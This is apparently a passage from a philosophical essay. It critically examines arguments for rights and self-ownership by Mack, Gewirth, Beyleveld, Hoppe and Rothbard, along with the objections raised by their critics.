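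Mack himself proposes that egoism and rights both follow from the idea that each person is an end in himself. Hank has an ultimate end of his own, so he has reason to pursue it rather than Wesley's. When Wesley recognises that Hank is an end in himself, he has reason not to treat Hank as a tool, though he has no duty to serve Hank's ends. This account protects Hank for the right reason and is close to our ordinary view of slavery.

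But Wesley might say that he does recognise that Hank has ends. He relies on it, because he controls Hank by threatening the things Hank cares about. The fact that Hank has an ultimate end gives Hank a reason to resist. It gives Wesley a reason to leave Hank alone only if we add a moral principle. That principle is very plausible, and perhaps we should accept it without proof, but Mack has not derived it from the claim that each person has reason to pursue his own good.

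### Gewirth's argument from what every agent needs

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to supply such a derivation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He begins with what a person must accept in order to act and works towards rights that everyone has. In outline, an agent has to reason like this:

1. I act for some end.
2. So I regard that end as good, at least in the sense that it seems worth pursuing.
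3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any end, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent who has ends.
6. So I must grant the same right to every agent.

Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" to mean the conditions people generally need to act successfully, such as life and health. He claims that any agent who denies that people have rights contradicts something the agent accepts by acting. He does not claim to prove outright that people have rights. If Gewirth is right, Allen is inconsistent regardless of what he wants.

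The early steps assume little. "Good" in step 2 need not mean morally good, so O'Neil's burglar can accept it. Step 3 is also easier to defend than Rand's claim about life, because Gewirth treats freedom and well-being as things people need, not as their ultimate ends. Helen, who prefers not to go on living, may need less well-being than others and for a shorter time, but she still needs some to mend her friend's clock.

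The trouble begins at step 4, which moves from a need to a right. Gewirth argues that if I refused to claim the right, I would have to accept that other people may take away my freedom and well-being. But I have already said that I must have them, and he thinks I cannot consistently hold both views.

Alasdair MacIntyre replied in *After Virtue* (1981) that rights, unlike needs, exist only where people have established rules. Claiming a right in a society without such rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. This argument may wrongly exclude some rights, since we often say that a slave had a right to freedom although the rules of his society denied it. Bernard Williams made a better objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent can decline to make a rule against interference without making one that permits it, because he need not make rules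 for other people at all.

Chess shows why Williams is right. A player who wants to win has to protect her king, and she will do whatever the rules allow to stop her opponent's attack. But she accepts that he is entitled to attack, and she does not think he ought to refrain. Allen can likewise resist anyone who threatens his freedom without accusing them of doing wrong.

*The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, is the most thorough defence of Gewirth and works through the published objections one at a time. Beyleveld would say that the chess player can take her attitude because she can lose the game and still pursue something else, whereas nobody who has lost all freedom and well-being can pursue anything. An agent therefore cannot accept interference with them for the sake of some other end, and her demand that others not interfere is as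 firm as her commitment to having ends at all. Beyleveld adds that the demand expresses the agent's own standpoint, so the argument does not first have to show that other people have reason to comply.

This shows that an agent has a stronger reason to resist losing her freedom than to resist losing a game. It is less clear that having a stronger reason to resist means that the attacker does wrong. Two shipwrecked sailors who each need the only plank may fight for it as hard as they can, and neither has to think the other is violating his rights.

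Beyleveld also defends the move from my right to everyone's. Suppose Allen says that he has rights because he is clever, and that his uncle, who is not clever, has none. Allen must then accept that he would have no rights if he were not clever. But step 4 was meant to show that he must claim the rights merely because he is an agent. So he cannot make them depend on cleverness, or on anything else that some agents lack, and he has to grant them to his uncle.

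If step 4 is sound, this is a very good argument, but Long's subscripts show that it depends on which kind of "ought" the step establishes. Suppose that Allen is entitled only to say "others ought(for me) not to take my freedom". This generalises to the claim that others ought(for the uncle) not to take the uncle's freedom, which Allen can accept while poisoning the uncle. For the argument to protect the uncle, Allen's original claim must be that other people have a duty to him which gives them reasons of their own. Beyleveld holds that every agent has to make this stronger claim, but the examples of the chess player and the sailors suggest that an agent need not make it.

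In later work Beyleveld also offered an easier argument, addressed to people who already believe in human rights. If human beings have any rights merely as human beings, he argues, they must have rights to the things they need in order to exercise any right at all. This seems persuasive, but it starts from a moral belief and so does not apply to Allen.

### Hoppe's argument from arguing

Hans-Hermann Hoppe looked for the needed commitment in argument rather than in action generally. He studied under the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel held that people accept certain norms by debating, such as trying to persuade each other without force. They drew social-democratic conclusions from this idea, but Hoppe used it to defend a society organised entirely around private property. In *On the Ethics of Argumentation* (2016), he singles out this argument as his most important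 contribution.

Kinsella (2002), in *Defending Argumentation Ethics*, reconstructs the argument with long quotations from Hoppe. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justify a claim about rights only by arguing for it. Anyone who denies this is arguing.
2. To argue for a rule is to offer it for everyone's acceptance, so it must apply to everyone without arbitrary exceptions.
3. Arguing is a peaceful activity in which each speaker uses his or her own body.
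4. So anyone who argues presupposes that each speaker has the right to exclusive control over his or her own body.
5. Speakers also need food, shelter and somewhere to stand, so people must be able to acquire things that nobody owns, and they do this by being the first to use them.
6. So nobody can argue for a different system of ownership without contradiction.

Hoppe modeled his argument on praxeology. In an essay on Mises Wire, he says he reaches Rothbard's conclusion about property by Mises's method of proof rather than through the natural-rights tradition. Kinsella, in *The Other Fields of Praxeology*, suggests that the argument may belong to a new branch of praxeology. Rothbard had listed the branches as the theories of the isolated individual, exchange, war and games, plus "unknown", and Kinsella would put Hoppe's ethics under "unknown".

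Rothbard was delighted with Hoppe's argument. In *Beyond Is and Ought* (1988), first published as part of a symposium in the magazine Liberty and reprinted by Mises Daily, he wrote that Hoppe had managed to "transcend the famous is/ought, fact/value dichotomy" and had made his own natural-rights position look "almost wimpy". He also wrote that Hoppe had proved him wrong by deducing an ethics of rights from self-evident axioms. Other contributors to the symposium were much less impressed. Leland Yeager thought Hoppe had offered only bald assertions.

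The most detailed criticism comes from two writers who share most of Hoppe's politics. Murphy and Callahan (2006), in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic*, first argue that even if the method works, it proves far less than Hoppe thinks. A person can debate with one kidney, so a speaker who says that the state may take a spare kidney for a sick patient does not contradict anything he needs to speak. He can also consistently say, while debating peacefully, that the government may conscript people during an invasion. And he can consistently grant rights only to the people he debates with. Aristotle could argue with other Greeks that barbarians were natural slaves without arguing with a barbarian.

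Murphy and Callahan's main objection to Hoppe is that using something is not the same as owning it. They imagine a believer who thinks that God owns our bodies and lends them to us on condition that we do not destroy them. The believer may be mistaken, but he can let his opponent speak without granting that she owns her tongue. They also imagine a follower of Henry George, the American writer on land reform, who holds that everybody should own some land. He argues that his opponents concede this whenever they let him stand somewhere to debate them. Hoppe would surely answer that using a patch of ground during a debate does not make it yours, and Murphy and Callahan make the same reply to his argument that we own our bodies.

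Hoppe's defenders have answered each of these points. In a passage that Kinsella quotes, Hoppe replies to the kidney objection that his critics confuse the physiology of arguing with its logic. On his account, we treat the other speaker as a person with one body, separate from ours, regardless of which organs talking requires. Anyone who claims part of that body is advocating conflict, when the purpose of argument is to resolve conflicts peacefully.

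This explains why Hoppe does not divide the body into necessary and unnecessary parts, but it relies on a claim about the purpose of argument. People argue for many purposes, often to find out what is true. Two historians can calmly debate whether a war was just, and one may conclude that it was. Libertarians, too, argue peacefully that people may use force against thieves. Since a person can argue peacefully for the use of force, Hoppe has to show that doing so is inconsistent in the case of the kidney but not in the case of the thief.

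On conscription, Hoppe says that his proof, like a mathematical proof, remains valid after the debate ends. Murphy and Callahan agree that proofs remain valid, but they deny that he has proved anything about what happens outside debates. Their example is a cinema that forbids talking during the film. The staff throw out a man who will not stop shouting, and he protests that the rule must be unjustifiable because it prevents him from debating it. He is wrong, because the owners could justify the rule beforehand. A defender of conscription can likewise try to justify it before anyone goes to the front.

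Kinsella's best reply, which concerns Aristotle, is that a rule giving rights only to Greeks is arbitrary unless some difference in the nature of things justifies it. This is a fair demand. Aristotle could not have met it, but he thought he had, because he believed that barbarians were less rational. His mistake was about barbarians, not about what he presupposed in arguing. Murphy and Callahan add that libertarians who keep animals rely on the same kind of distinction, since nobody consults the animals about being kept. The rule about kidneys passes Kinsella's test more easily, because it can apply to everyone with two healthy kidneys, including the person who proposes it.

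Kinsella quotes the Belgian legal philosopher Frank van Dun on the believer who thinks that God owns us. Van Dun complains that Murphy and Callahan neglect the context of argumentation. He distinguishes arguing about God from arguing with God, and says that only an argument with God could settle whether God owns us. This objection seems beside the point, because Murphy and Callahan need only a speaker who can deny that people own themselves without contradicting himself. The believer can do that even if he could never prove his view.

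Kinsella's more interesting defence of ownership does not depend on debate. I control my arm directly, but I can control yours only indirectly, for instance by threatening you. A slave owner uses direct control of his own body to give orders, so he cannot consistently deny that direct control makes a body one's own. Property rules are meant to prevent conflict, but any rule that gives a slave's limbs to someone else will produce it, because the slave keeps direct control of them.

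The first half of this argument assumes that the slave owner bases his claim to his own body on direct control. He may instead base it on the law or on his supposed superiority, in which case he is wrong but consistent. The second half is also doubtful. A rule of slavery leads to conflict when slaves disobey it, but so does a rule against theft when thieves disobey it. Any clear rule would prevent conflict if everyone followed it. We need a reason other than peace to prefer the rule that lets people govern themselves, and the obvious one is that slavery wrongs the slave.

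Recent writers still disagree about the argument. Dominiak (2023), in *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, defends Hoppe using the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinctions between the relations we call "rights". I have a liberty to speak if I have no duty to be silent, and a claim to speak if you have a duty not to stop me. Dominiak maintains that this analysis supports Hoppe's premise that we cannot deny an opponent's self-ownership in argument without presupposing it. A serious debater plausibly grants her opponent a liberty to speak, and probably a claim not to be silenced by force. But ownership includes much more, such as the power to sell and claims that last after the conversation, and the defence succeeds only if arguing presupposes these too. *Limited Self-Ownership* holds that even the most generous reading of Hoppe's argument fails, and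 that earlier critics gave many counterexamples without explaining the error behind them. *Dissecting Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics* is also critical, but only of Hoppe's own version, since Kinsella, van Dun and others have developed different ones.

Rothbard's claim about the is-ought gap would be too strong even if all of Hoppe's steps were sound. Hoppe would have shown that people who argue accept a norm and that nobody can consistently argue against it, but not that the norm is correct. Rothbard's argument about the value of life has the same gap. Hoppe's argument also starts from norms rather than facts. Kinsella says that Hoppe uses norms which speakers presuppose to rule out other norms, which is consistent with Hume's law. Finally, Allen does not have to argue with anyone. He can poison his uncle without saying a word and decline to justify it if someone later asks.

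### Whether control makes a person an owner

Rothbard had his own arguments for self-ownership before he praised Hoppe's. Zwolinski's *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism* (2026) examines two of Rothbard's arguments and replies to the economist Walter Block, who had defended them.

Rothbard first infers that Crusoe owns his body from the fact that he naturally controls it. Zwolinski compares Crusoe with a thief, who controls a stolen purse but does not own it. Block answers that the thief is the owner "de facto", or in practice, but not "de jure", or by right. Zwolinski welcomes this distinction because it is the point of his objection. Crusoe's control of his limbs makes him an owner in practice, like the thief, but Rothbard needs to show that he is an owner by right, since only that would make it wrong for Friday to enslave him.

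Rothbard's other argument works by elimination. Either each person fully owns himself, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone else, or some people own others. He rejects the second option because nobody could do anything without the permission of the whole world, and the third because it discriminates unfairly. He concludes that each person fully owns himself.

Unlike the argument from control, this one openly uses value judgments that few people would dispute, namely that paralysis would be bad and that discrimination is unfair. Zwolinski objects that the list of alternatives is incomplete. A woman might have the right to choose her work but not to sell her kidneys, or she might control her own body and still owe modest taxes or help in an emergency. Most people in most societies live under arrangements of this kind.

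Block replies that categories can be useful even if some cases fall between them. We still speak of left-handed and right-handed people, although some people are ambidextrous. Zwolinski agrees, but points out that Rothbard is ruling out some positions to prove that another is correct, not merely sorting them. Showing that a man is not left-handed does not prove that he is right-handed, because he might be ambidextrous. Zwolinski therefore calls Rothbard's argument invalid. Strictly speaking, it is valid but rests on the false premise that there are only three options.

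Block also imagines each of us owning 99% of himself, with everyone else owning the remaining 1%. He thinks even this would be ruinous, because someone in the world is always in dire need, so nobody could call his life his own. Zwolinski answers that duties to help usually have limits, such as distance, the burden on the helper and what the helper is able to do. A duty to pull a drowning child out of the water at one's feet does not imply a duty to spend one's life relieving famines abroad. To defend full self-ownership against such limited duties, Rothbard would have to show that a passer-by owes the drowning child nothing, and Crusoe's control over his own arms does not show that.
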